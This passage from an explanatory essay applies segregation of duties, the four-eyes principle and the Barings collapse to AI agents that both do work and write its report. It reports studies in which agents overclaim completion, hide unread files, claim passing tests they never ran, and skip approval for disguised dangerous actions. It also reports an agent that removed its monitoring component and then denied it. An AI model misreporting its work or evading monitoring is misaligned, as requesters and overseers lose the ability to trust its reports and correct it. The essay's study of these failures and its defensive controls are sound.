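# Segregation of duties and the four-eyes principle when AI agents do the work and report it

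## The duties that internal control keeps apart

Segregation of duties means dividing a process so that no one party can both commit an error or fraud and hide it. It is part of internal control, the rules and checks an organisation uses to protect its assets and keep its records accurate. A familiar example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Accountants developed the practice over centuries, and control standards such as the COSO framework for companies and the security catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency, now call for it.

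Organisations have begun to give some of this divided work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or making payments, over many steps and with little supervision. Its report is its own written account of what it did, while its action log is a record of its tool calls and their results, kept by the software around it. Organisations developed segregation of duties for human staff, and its logic is easiest to see in an ordinary office.

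Practitioners sort the work in a transaction into four duties. Authorising means deciding that the transaction may go ahead. Executing means carrying it out and includes custody of the asset, so anyone who can move the money holds this duty, whatever their job title. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Verifying means comparing the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement or a stock count.

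### One supplier payment

Suppose a manufacturer buys a pump for £4,800 from a supplier it has never used before. A purchasing manager first approves the supplier, whose name and bank details go into the vendor file. This approval is already an important authorisation, because a sham supplier in the file can collect money repeatedly. After the pump and invoice arrive, a clerk enters the invoice, a purchasing officer confirms that the goods came and that the price matches the order, and a supervisor approves payment. A cashier then sends £4,800 from the firm's bank account, and a bookkeeper posts the payment to the ledger.

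At the end of the month, an employee who took no part in the transactions or in recording them compares the bank statement with the ledger and investigates every difference. This comparison, called a reconciliation, is useful because the bank and the firm recorded the same events independently.

The table gives each pair of duties to one person and leaves the other two duties in honest hands.

| Duties that one person holds | What that person could do | Why it might stay hidden |
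|---|---|---|
| Authorising and executing | Approve an invoice from a sham supplier and pay it | The bookkeeper sees a proper approval, and the bank statement agrees with the ledger |
| Authorising and recording | Approve the sham invoice and let an honest cashier pay it | The person posts the cost to a large, busy account where £4,800 attracts no questions |
| Authorising and verifying | Approve the sham invoice | Any query at the end of the month goes to the person who approved it |
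| Executing and recording | Send the £4,800 to a private account | The ledger names the real supplier, and a colleague who compares only amounts finds no difference |
| Executing and verifying | Send the £4,800 to a private account | The same person certifies that the bank statement matches the ledger |
| Recording and verifying | Post false entries, perhaps to cover for a thief elsewhere | Nobody else compares the ledger with the bank |

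None of these concealments is perfect. For example, a real supplier whose money went astray will eventually telephone. Someone who holds only the last pair of duties has no access to money, so they cannot steal alone. But every row applies to honest mistakes as well as theft. A cashier who accidentally pays an invoice twice and also does the reconciliation may well misread the second payment again when reconciling.

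### Second approvals and later checks

The four-eyes principle requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect. Banks call the person who prepares a transaction the maker and the person who approves it the checker. The principle is narrower than segregation of duties because it adds a single approval step and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. A firm could require two signatures on every payment and still let one of the signatories keep the ledger and reconcile the bank account.

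Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), described a device that enforced the four-eyes principle in hardware. A bank clerk typed a payment instruction into a sealed hand-held unit. One officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team then had to confirm the details on its screen, in either order. The unit produced an eight-digit code only after both had confirmed, and this code proved to the receiving branch that the instruction was genuine. Managers activated one or two officers from each team every day, which made it harder for a corrupt pair to plan ahead. The clerk needed no password, because the officers were responsible for the accuracy of whatever they approved. Several thousand units were in use.

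The two-person rule is stricter because both people must be present and act together. In a US Minuteman missile crew, each officer can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes, and the slots for the launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. The officers check that the order is genuine, but the procedure does not require them to judge whether it is sane. A second person generally protects only against the faults that the procedure requires them to check for.

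Both rules are preventive controls, which stop an action before it happens. Reconciliation is a detective control, which finds the problem afterwards. Preventive controls delay every transaction, including legitimate ones, while detective controls let work proceed but leave any loss in place until someone looks, and by then the money may have gone abroad. Offices have usually needed both. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) points out that separation in a paper-based system depends on employees who refuse to process improper vouchers and on auditors who later discover the ones that got through.

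### Why dividing the work helps

Separating duties reduces honest errors because a mistake gets through only if the second person also misses it. If a clerk gets one invoice in 50 wrong, and a checker misses one in five of those errors, then one invoice in 250 goes through wrong. In general, the rate is *p* × *m*, where *p* is the chance that the first person makes an error and *m* is the chance that the second person misses that error. If the checker signs without reading, *m* is 1 and the rate remains one in 50.

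A thief will work around a check that would catch an honest clerk's mistake, but separating duties stops the thief by making fraud require an accomplice. In Sandhu's example, one clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so all three would have to conspire. The thief would have to propose the fraud without knowing which colleagues are safe to ask, and a colleague may refuse or report the proposal before any money has moved. Many potential thieves presumably never ask. An accomplice who agrees wants a share and can confess later.

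This argument assumes that the second person is a separate person with a conscience, or at least a job to lose. It weakens when the two are close friends or when one decides the other's pay.

### Where the division fails

Dividing duties raises the number of people a fraud needs, so the control fails if that many people collude. Override by managers is harder to deal with. A manager who can tell the bookkeeper what to post, or change who has access to the payment system, can bypass the division of duties and may need only an obedient subordinate rather than a willing accomplice.

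Separating duties also adds staff costs. The pump example needed at least six people, which a firm with five employees does not have. The Association of Corporate Treasurers noted that companies sometimes say they are too small, or have too little work, to justify separate staff, and warned senior managers to recognise the risk they were taking. Larger offices can have the same problem at lunchtime. Nash and Poland observed that sometimes only one authorised person is present, and that if the security rules then stop the work, staff will break the rules, for example by borrowing passwords. A borrowed password is worse than an open exception because the record shows two names where one person acted, and an auditor who reads it will conclude that the control worked.

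A firm that cannot divide duties can use a compensating control, a later or broader check that makes up for the missing division. For example, the owner of a small company might have the bank send statements directly to her and read the payees each month. This will not stop a bad payment, but she may well find it afterward if the bookkeeper cannot alter the statement before she sees it.

### Barings

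Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after one employee in Singapore had both made trades and controlled the records of them. The Bank of England inquiry produced the official account, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of the subsidiary Barings Futures Singapore. His authorised business was arbitrage, which meant buying a futures contract on one exchange while selling the equivalent on another, and keeping the small difference in price. Because the two positions cancel out, the business should carry little risk. Leeson was instead making large one-way bets, and losing money on them. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he effectively controlled both the front office, which trades, and the back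 office, which confirms, settles and records the trades. *Not Just One Man*, a case study based largely on the inquiry report, says this gave him the final say on payments, confirmations, accounting entries, reconciliation statements and position reports. He therefore executed, recorded and verified his own trades, and by trading beyond his mandate he in effect authorised them too.

Leeson hid the losses mostly by clerical means. He put them in account 88888, an error account of the kind firms keep for trades they cannot immediately match. In July 1992 he asked a systems consultant to remove this account from the daily reports sent electronically to London. He then traded between account 88888 and the bank's legitimate arbitrage accounts at market prices, and told the settlements staff to change the prices in the books. On 23 January 1995, for instance, account 88888 bought 3,000 contracts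 from an arbitrage account at 17,810, but the books showed 18,815. The change moved about 1.5 billion yen of apparent profit into the arbitrage account and left the matching loss in 88888.

According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a later court judgment, Leeson handled reporting dates separately. In most months from February 1993, he had false entries made that brought the account to zero at the end of the month, and the staff reversed them the next day.

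For 1994 Leeson reported a profit of £28.5 million, but the actual result was a loss of £185 million. The hidden losses reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and closing the positions brought the total to £927 million. The whole group's recorded capital at the end of 1994 was about £350 million.

Head office in London had the means to find out. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that head office sent the money to Singapore with no independent check on the requests and no attempt to reconcile them to any known trading position (Hansard, 1995). Throughout, London also received information on account 88888 in a file of margin payments (the deposits that an exchange requires against open trades), but nobody analysed it.

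In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. According to *Not Just One Man*, they wanted him to give up four tasks: supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off both the reconciliations with the Singapore exchange and the bank reconciliations. A regional manager told them that Leeson would stop at once, but he gave up none of these tasks. In response to a proposal that an experienced person run the back office, senior managers said there was not enough work for a full-time post. In a passage quoted by The Independent, the inquiry said that timely action up to February 1995 could probably have saved the group. At the end of January the losses were still only a quarter of the final figure.

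The 2003 judgment in a case against the subsidiary's auditors gives some reason for caution about how much of this to attribute to the joined duties. The judge found that control of both offices was usual for small brokers in Singapore and raised the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. But that finding concerned what an auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, and it is hard to reconcile with the judge's other finding that the auditors' procedures would have caught any unauthorised trading unless someone hid it by fraudulently bringing balances to zero. Leeson could do that because he ran the books. The judge also criticised management severely, and cut the damages for the first four months of 1994 by 80 per cent because of the company's own fault. Most plausibly, the joined duties made the concealment possible, and London's failure to compare its records with Leeson's let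 it continue for two and a half years.

### The rule in software

As firms moved their ledgers onto computers, they needed software to enforce the controls that clerks and supervisors had enforced by hand. Military computer security offered limited help because it dealt mainly with who could read which data. David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses care most about whether their data are correct, and proposed a model for keeping data correct.

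In the Clark–Wilson model, users change important data only by running certified procedures, which are programs that someone has examined and found to take the data from one valid state to another. A certified payment procedure, for example, would always reduce the cash balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. To keep duties separate, anyone who certifies a procedure or adds an entry for it to the list may not run it. Each procedure must log enough for someone to reconstruct what happened.

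Firms that use certified programs still need to divide duties among people, because a program can keep the books consistent with one another but cannot verify that an ordered pump arrived. Nash and Poland, following Clark and Wilson, explained that a system normally has no direct way to check that its data match the real world. Firms ensure the match indirectly, by splitting the operation into parts and giving each part to a different person.

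Static separation, one of two ways to enforce the split, never lets anyone hold more than one of the separated roles. For example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Security researchers state the general policy with a number *k*, requiring that no group of *k* − 1 users together hold all the permissions that a task needs. A conspiracy would therefore need at least *k* people. For the four duties, *k* = 2 is a weak requirement, because it prevents one person from holding all four but allows one person to hold three, which is roughly what Barings gave Leeson on paper. Assigning each duty to a different person requires *k* = 4.

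Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on the same item. Nash and Poland thought this was closer to how offices work, where an idle purchasing officer may help with a backlog of invoices as long as someone else verifies the ones that officer entered. Their rule allows a user to carry out a transaction on an item only if the user has permission for that type of transaction and has carried out no other transaction on that item. To apply the rule, they proposed attaching a label to each invoice with a space for every step. The system records on the label the name of whoever completes a step and blocks that person from the other steps.

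Sandhu's version works the same way for a cheque. The record starts as a plan in which a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. As each step is completed, the name of the person who did it replaces the role. Once Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the system will reject Tom if he tries to issue the cheque, though he may issue cheques on vouchers that other people prepared. This record is essential when supervisors can stand in for absent clerks, because otherwise a supervisor could prepare a voucher and then approve it.

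The method suits short-lived items such as vouchers better than lasting ones such as accounts. An account may receive hundreds of entries in a firm with a few dozen clerks, so a system cannot require a different person for each entry. Sandhu's solution was to let accounts change only through steps on a voucher, where the system can enforce the separation. He added that a supervisor who opens an account should not approve cheques against it. The same precaution applies to the vendor file, so the manager who added the pump supplier should not approve its invoices.

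Both papers also propose ways around the lunchtime problem. Nash and Poland would let a second authorised user rerun a completed step and take over responsibility for it, which frees the first user to do the next one. Sandhu would go further and change only the name on the step, without rerunning it. The two steps then carry different names, but one person has done both, and the protection depends on whether the new signatory checks the work.

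Sandhu finally considered an office in which programs make the decisions. Some had argued that one program could then handle preparation, approval and issue, provided its programmer did not use it in production. Sandhu disagreed. He wanted three programs and a rule that no single programmer could modify all of them, so that the separation would apply to the people who write, maintain and install the software. This works well for programs whose decision rules a programmer wrote in advance. But an AI agent works out many of its steps as it goes, so separating its programmers does much less to separate its duties.

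## One agent that does the work and writes the report

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually sends a short report to the requester, the person who assigned it. The requester may have been away while the agent edited files, ran commands or entered invoices, and may read only the report. The same agent has then both done the work and recorded it, as Leeson did at Barings.

Unlike Leeson, the agent normally does not control every record of its work, because the action log also shows what it did. But a coding session often contains dozens of tool calls, and a busy requester has little reason to go through them instead of relying on the agent's own readable summary.

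### What each duty loses

A requester authorises a task in a sentence or two and leaves the agent to choose the steps. The requester then relies on the agent's report to make further decisions, such as whether to merge the code, release the payment or start the next job. A wrong report can therefore lead the requester to approve something they would otherwise have refused.

When an agent writes up its own work, nobody else handles the paperwork, so the work loses a second look. In an office, the bookkeeper who records a payment handles the cashier's paperwork and may notice that the payee is odd or that the same amount went out yesterday. This catches mistakes, even though nobody calls it a check.

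Reports become less accurate because they repeat mistakes made in the work. An agent that edits the wrong settings page, believing it is the right one, will report that it edited the right one. Missing steps also become hard to see, because the agent writes its report in free prose. By contrast, the label that Nash and Poland wanted to attach to each invoice had a space for every step, so a missing step would leave a blank.

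Verification is weakened most, because it needs evidence from outside the books and the requester has only the report. If the agent misread the request, its own tests may still pass and look like verification, because it chose them with the same understanding of the task that guided its work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3 per cent of all failed runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would actually do or tested a stand-in. For example, an internal routine might pass its test while the live service still behaved the old way.

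The same thing happens in office work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent that created orders, selected vendors and generated invoices in business software. It did the simple jobs well, but on harder ones it sometimes took code that ran correctly as proof that it had done the job. In one case it ignored a rule that days off must be consecutive and reported success.

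### Omission, overclaim and inherited error

A wrong report can contain an omission, an overclaim or an inherited error. An omission is a gap in the work that the agent does not disclose. An overclaim is a statement that the agent did work when the action log shows it did not. An inherited error is a mistake in the work that the agent never noticed and so repeats in the report as fact. The table shows how each could arise when a requester asks an agent to review 100 files.

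| Fault | What happened | What the action log would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent read 60 files and did not mention the other 40 | The gap, if someone looks for files that the agent never opened |
| Overclaim | The agent read 60 files and wrote that it had read all 100 | The contradiction between the statement and the log |
| Inherited error | The agent read all 100 files, misunderstood one and reported that it was sound | Nothing wrong, because the agent did open the file |

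In the last row, the log and the report agree because the agent based both its actions and its report on the same misunderstanding. To find the mistake, someone has to read the file again, which auditors call re-performance, or consult something outside the session.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often reports are unfaithful in ordinary use. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents, and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One author checked each report against the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted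 it or if it asserted more than the records established. They did not call a claim unfaithful merely because there was no test.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. These counts exclude claims that could not be settled, so the true share in this sample may well be higher.

In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 235 (69.3 per cent) overstated the success of the work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request (the proposed change awaiting review) drew on a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the requested change never reached the pull request.

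Another 45 claims (13.3 per cent) misreported something the agent had observed. For example, one agent reported 14 pending to-do items when its directory listing contained ten. In 42 claims (12.4 per cent), the agent gave an incorrect or unsupported technical explanation. In 28 (8.3 per cent), it attributed real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent announced that the live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a result for an older version. A few claims belong to more than one group.

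Only 13 of the 339 claims were about whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. Many of the others came from agents that had done real work and concluded too much from it. The log of the "Done" session, for instance, contains a successful push. Inherited errors therefore seem to outnumber false statements about actions here, though the set includes only problems that a user noticed and the agent conceded.

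Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, as a few long cases raised the average. These figures exclude the time the user spent reading and thinking between messages, which probably matters more.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the records that precede the report, using the four groups above as a guide. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it caught 87.0 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7 per cent of them, and 78.8 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

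In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only after the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the simpler version did not. It also raised some false alarms. For example, it flagged a file's existence as unconfirmed, although a standard installation command always creates that file. According to the paper, its own annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate the detector's score. Because the detector works from the records, it is weakest at catching inherited errors that left no trace in them.

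Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the log a report covers. They used all 5,851 sessions in the release of SWE-chat they studied, so their results and those of Yang and colleagues come from the same pool of developers. The typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the session's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored about 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

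Both numbers look worse than they are. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as a reference to only one update. The reconstruction score also penalises short reports heavily, though a summary with 59 entries would be too long for most readers. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a requester cannot tell from a thin report that the work went badly.

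A human reader also checked 99 claims against their logs. One agent reported that all tests passed after a session in which it had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push. Anyone with the log could find these overclaims in a minute or two. The language model used to judge claims accepted 66 of the 99, while the human reader accepted 36.

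They also asked whether reports drift toward the plan that the agent announced at the start. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences drawn from six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. The score is the share of the report's sequence that appears in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appears in the same order in the log. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but instead reads twice and writes. It then reports that it read, wrote and executed. The whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the score is one-third.

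Across 2,327 sessions, the score rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this rise follows from how the score is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the report also shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, so the score cannot be above zero. But when the work departed a long way from the plan, the score was typically positive, which the calculation does not guarantee. This suggests a danger for authorising, because a requester who approved a plan may receive a report that resembles it even though the agent did something else.

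### Reviews with known contents

In real sessions, researchers have to work out afterwards what a complete job would have been. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by building the jobs themselves. In each of the five tasks in their test, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The collections range from 100 files of code to 519 planning documents, and each contains between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response disabled. The files in every task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models in the study, so those agents did not need to skip any. The researchers also prompted each agent to report how it had scoped the review.

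The measurement was lenient, since a file counted as read if one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it can start). A language model then judged whether the agent had admitted any gap, failed to mention it, or claimed a full review.

Across 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9 per cent. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the gap. In total, 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs were misleading.

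Agents admitted a gap in 152 runs. In the other 988, they had opened every file in only 366, or 37 per cent. A requester in this test who assumed full coverage because a report disclosed no gap would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their readers knew that the review was partial. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8 per cent of the others, so the misses come largely from incomplete reading. The false claim does not cause the misses, but it hides the incomplete reading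 from the report's readers.

These rates come from demanding reviews and would probably be lower for short tasks. Smyth and colleagues deliberately used large collections with scattered evidence, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may make Anthropic's models look worse in the comparison.

### Mistakes the agent does not notice

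OverclaimBench also found inherited errors in a separate check, which gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to sign the proof off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. A log would confirm that the model had read the file.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such errors last. Ten coding agents were given 73 tasks, each of which built up one software feature over two to ten stages. The agent kept its own code from stage to stage, and nobody told it whether a stage had passed the researchers' hidden tests. The agents passed the first stage in 62.7 per cent of cases but produced a working finished feature in 28.5 per cent. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9 per cent contained an error from an earlier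 stage. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Some of the agents were built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than the models in OverclaimBench.

This gives a rough value for *m*, the chance that a checker misses an error. The invoice checker missed one in five, but an agent left to notice its own earlier mistakes would miss about 19 in 20, so an error rate of one in 50 would fall only to about one in 53. Nobody in this experiment told the agents that anything was wrong, and directly asking them to recheck might well lower *m*.

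Agents show a similar habit on longer projects. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on chains of five to 15 programming jobs, each with a time limit of two to four hours. The best model completed the whole chain in 18.5 per cent of its attempts. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

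Some agents that falsely reported success already had the evidence of failure. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, found that Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9 per cent. The researchers then showed the last images each agent had received to a judge that had taken no part in the work. The judge recognised 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's. The agents had usually made these claims without looking again. An agent checking its own work is an extreme case of dependence, which is the degree to which a checker is more likely to miss an error because the first party made it.

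### What users notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to identify 6,623 instances in which users described an agent handling a task badly. The agent gave a false account of some kind in 17.3 per cent of these instances, including 10.3 per cent in which it misreported its own actions. One user asked for changes to 15 files and later discovered that the agent had not updated one of them, although it had reported otherwise. In a further 11.5 per cent, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, often from a plan the user had approved.

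Complaint counts cannot measure how often reports are wrong, because people complain only about what they notice. The most common complaint, at 15.4 per cent, was about agents that kept running without making progress, which is easy to notice. The researchers therefore also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. Users generally expected the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice (the rank correlation between severity and visibility was −0.61). False accounts of the agent's actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the ranking of any single kind is uncertain.

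Users who described how they would respond to misrepresentation tended to propose checking the agent's work by hand. That restores some of the lost verification but uses up time that delegation was supposed to save. One Reddit user complained that supervising the agent took several times longer than doing the job alone.

### Whether it matters if the agent meant it

Most of these failures look like error rather than deceit, so a control that people associate with embezzlement may seem an odd response. Researchers mostly avoid claims about motive. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) call a report unfaithful when the agent claimed or strongly implied that it had completed the task as required, but its recorded steps don't support that conclusion. They treat this as a mismatch rather than as evidence of intentional deception. Smyth and colleagues likewise define an overclaim without reference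 to intent.

But segregation of duties also guards against honest mistakes, such as the cashier's double payment. If a wrong report leads a requester to release faulty software, the harm is the same whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

Unlike a careless clerk's errors, agents' errors also tend to make the results look better than they were. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that work was complete. One also left out four tasks on which the agent's final version had become worse. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may produce this tendency if the people or programs that grade a model see a convincing summary and cannot tell whether the work was done. They did not test that explanation.

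Some false reports are hard to explain as honest mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents claimed success on fake evidence in 26 per cent of failed coding runs, and began to do so at the point where the run could no longer recover. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a monitoring component and then told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent's intent matters mainly for deciding how well an organisation must protect the second record, since an agent that only makes mistakes will not try to alter it.

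### Agents that admit gaps

Some agents disclose what they left undone, but the rate varies widely by model. The table covers the OverclaimBench runs in which the agent left at least one file unread. Each model had 100 runs in total, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40 because it refused three of the five tasks.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review |
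|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 (41%) | 0 | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 (35%) | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 (33%) | 5 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 (25%) | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 (24%) | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 (18%) | 5 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 (17%) | 14 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 (15%) | 12 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 (15%) | 15 | 42 |
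| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 (10%) | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 (5%) | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 (4%) | 31 | 44 |

Even the most candid model, Claude Opus 5, misled its reader in more than half of its incomplete runs. Whenever it left out a gap in its review, it also claimed full coverage. Grok-4.6 usually left out such gaps too, but it seldom falsely claimed a full review.

A requester can believe an agent that admits it failed or only partly finished. *AgentSWE* examined 21 reports containing such admissions, and the records contradicted none of them. But a requester can learn little from a report without an admission. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to make admissions more common by training GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later,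 still misled in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

Another approach is to spread the work over more agents. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews with six models, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9 to 69.6 per cent. It also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600.

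With subagents, the reports were less candid about the remaining gaps, and the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. Misleading reviews fell from 276 runs to 183, while honest admissions fell from 66 to 12. A requester would therefore see fewer misleading reports, but would also get much less warning when a review was incomplete. Admissions may have fallen partly because the remaining gaps were generally smaller and easier to overlook. It may also matter that the main agent now writes up files it has not opened, using reports from the subagents that did. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

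## Approval before an action takes effect

A report reaches the requester after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has paid the wrong supplier or deleted the wrong file. For actions such as payments and deletions, an organisation can apply the four-eyes principle by having a person, the approver, decide beforehand whether the proposed action may go ahead. Many agent products already pause for approval. But clicking "approve" restores the separation of duties only if the approver judges the actual action and the software then carries out that action and no other.

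Suppose the manufacturer that bought the pump now uses an agent to handle invoices, and the agent proposes to pay the £4,800. The table shows the steps of the approval, from proposal to record.

| Step | In the pump payment | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent submits the payee, bank account, amount and invoice number as separate fields | The approver gets a vague request that fits several payments |
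| Freeze | Software outside the agent's control stores a fixed copy | Someone changes the bank account while the approver is deciding |
| Show | The approver sees the stored payment beside the order, delivery note and invoice | The approver judges the agent's description instead |
| Decide | The approver answers by a deadline, and no answer means no | The payment goes out because the approver was on holiday |
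| Tie | The approval carries a code calculated from the stored payment | Someone uses the approval for a different payment |
| Use once | The payment software marks the approval as spent | The firm pays the supplier twice |
| Record | The software logs the proposal, the decision, the approver and the result | Nobody can establish later who approved what |

### Deciding when to ask

The easiest arrangement is to tell the agent to seek approval before it does anything dangerous. Jing (2026) tried this in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* with Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received the same instruction and judged each of 150 proposed actions five times, and the majority answer counted as its decision. Of the 59 dangerous actions that were disguised, Opus 5 let 53 through, DeepSeek 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59.

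The scoring was harsh, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that followed the instruction and asked would still have failed. But GPT-6 Astra chose to go ahead without asking in 67.3 per cent of its answers, or about 505 of 750. Only 305 of the 750 concerned cases that were neither openly dangerous nor disguised, so it must have gone ahead in at least 200 of the 445 answers about dangerous or disguised cases. The models' repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

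Jing's alternative takes the decision away from the model and divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate applies fixed rules to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a human. An executor carries out only actions that have passed the gate, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot edit the gate, the rules or the log. It can submit an action as a form, with an operation from a fixed list and the full location of each file, so the gate does not have to interpret a free-form command. *Concordat* (2026), a system for programming agents, similarly allows the model to request a human decision but allows only the approver to make it.

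### Keeping the approved action unchanged

An approver may take an hour to answer, and the proposal can change in the meantime. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a design in which separate components propose an action, decide on it, issue the authorisation, verify it and carry the action out. The design guarantees that every action it admits has a verified authorisation, but this assumes that the executed action is identical to the verified one. Goujon reports no measurements, and this assumption has often failed in tests of working software.

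Software can enforce the match between the approved action and the one carried out with a digest, a short code calculated from the full contents of a file or request. Changing a single character changes the digest. The gate calculates the digest when it approves the action. The executor recalculates it just before acting and stops if the two differ.

Jing's first version computed the digest from the agent's stated intention instead of the file that would run. In two of seven tests that changed the file after approval, the system deleted a decoy file. Once the check covered the file's exact bytes, none of the seven changed files ran. Across 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval, checking the exact bytes raised the share blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent. The byte check made no difference to disguised actions, which are already harmful when they reach the gate.

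Under European rules for remote payments, the code that a payer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends this to every detail of an agent's action. In this design, a gateway on a separate machine stores the proposed action, and the approver's phone signs a digest of it. The gateway then carries out the stored copy, and it runs nothing if the agent resubmits a different action.

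The same researchers examined ten software frameworks for building and running agents, and could test eight approval mechanisms for whether they tied the approval to the exact action. Three did, one did so partly, and four let somebody change the action after approval. In simulated attacks, changing the action after approval worked every time when the approval named only the session, and never when it named the exact action.

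### What the approver sees

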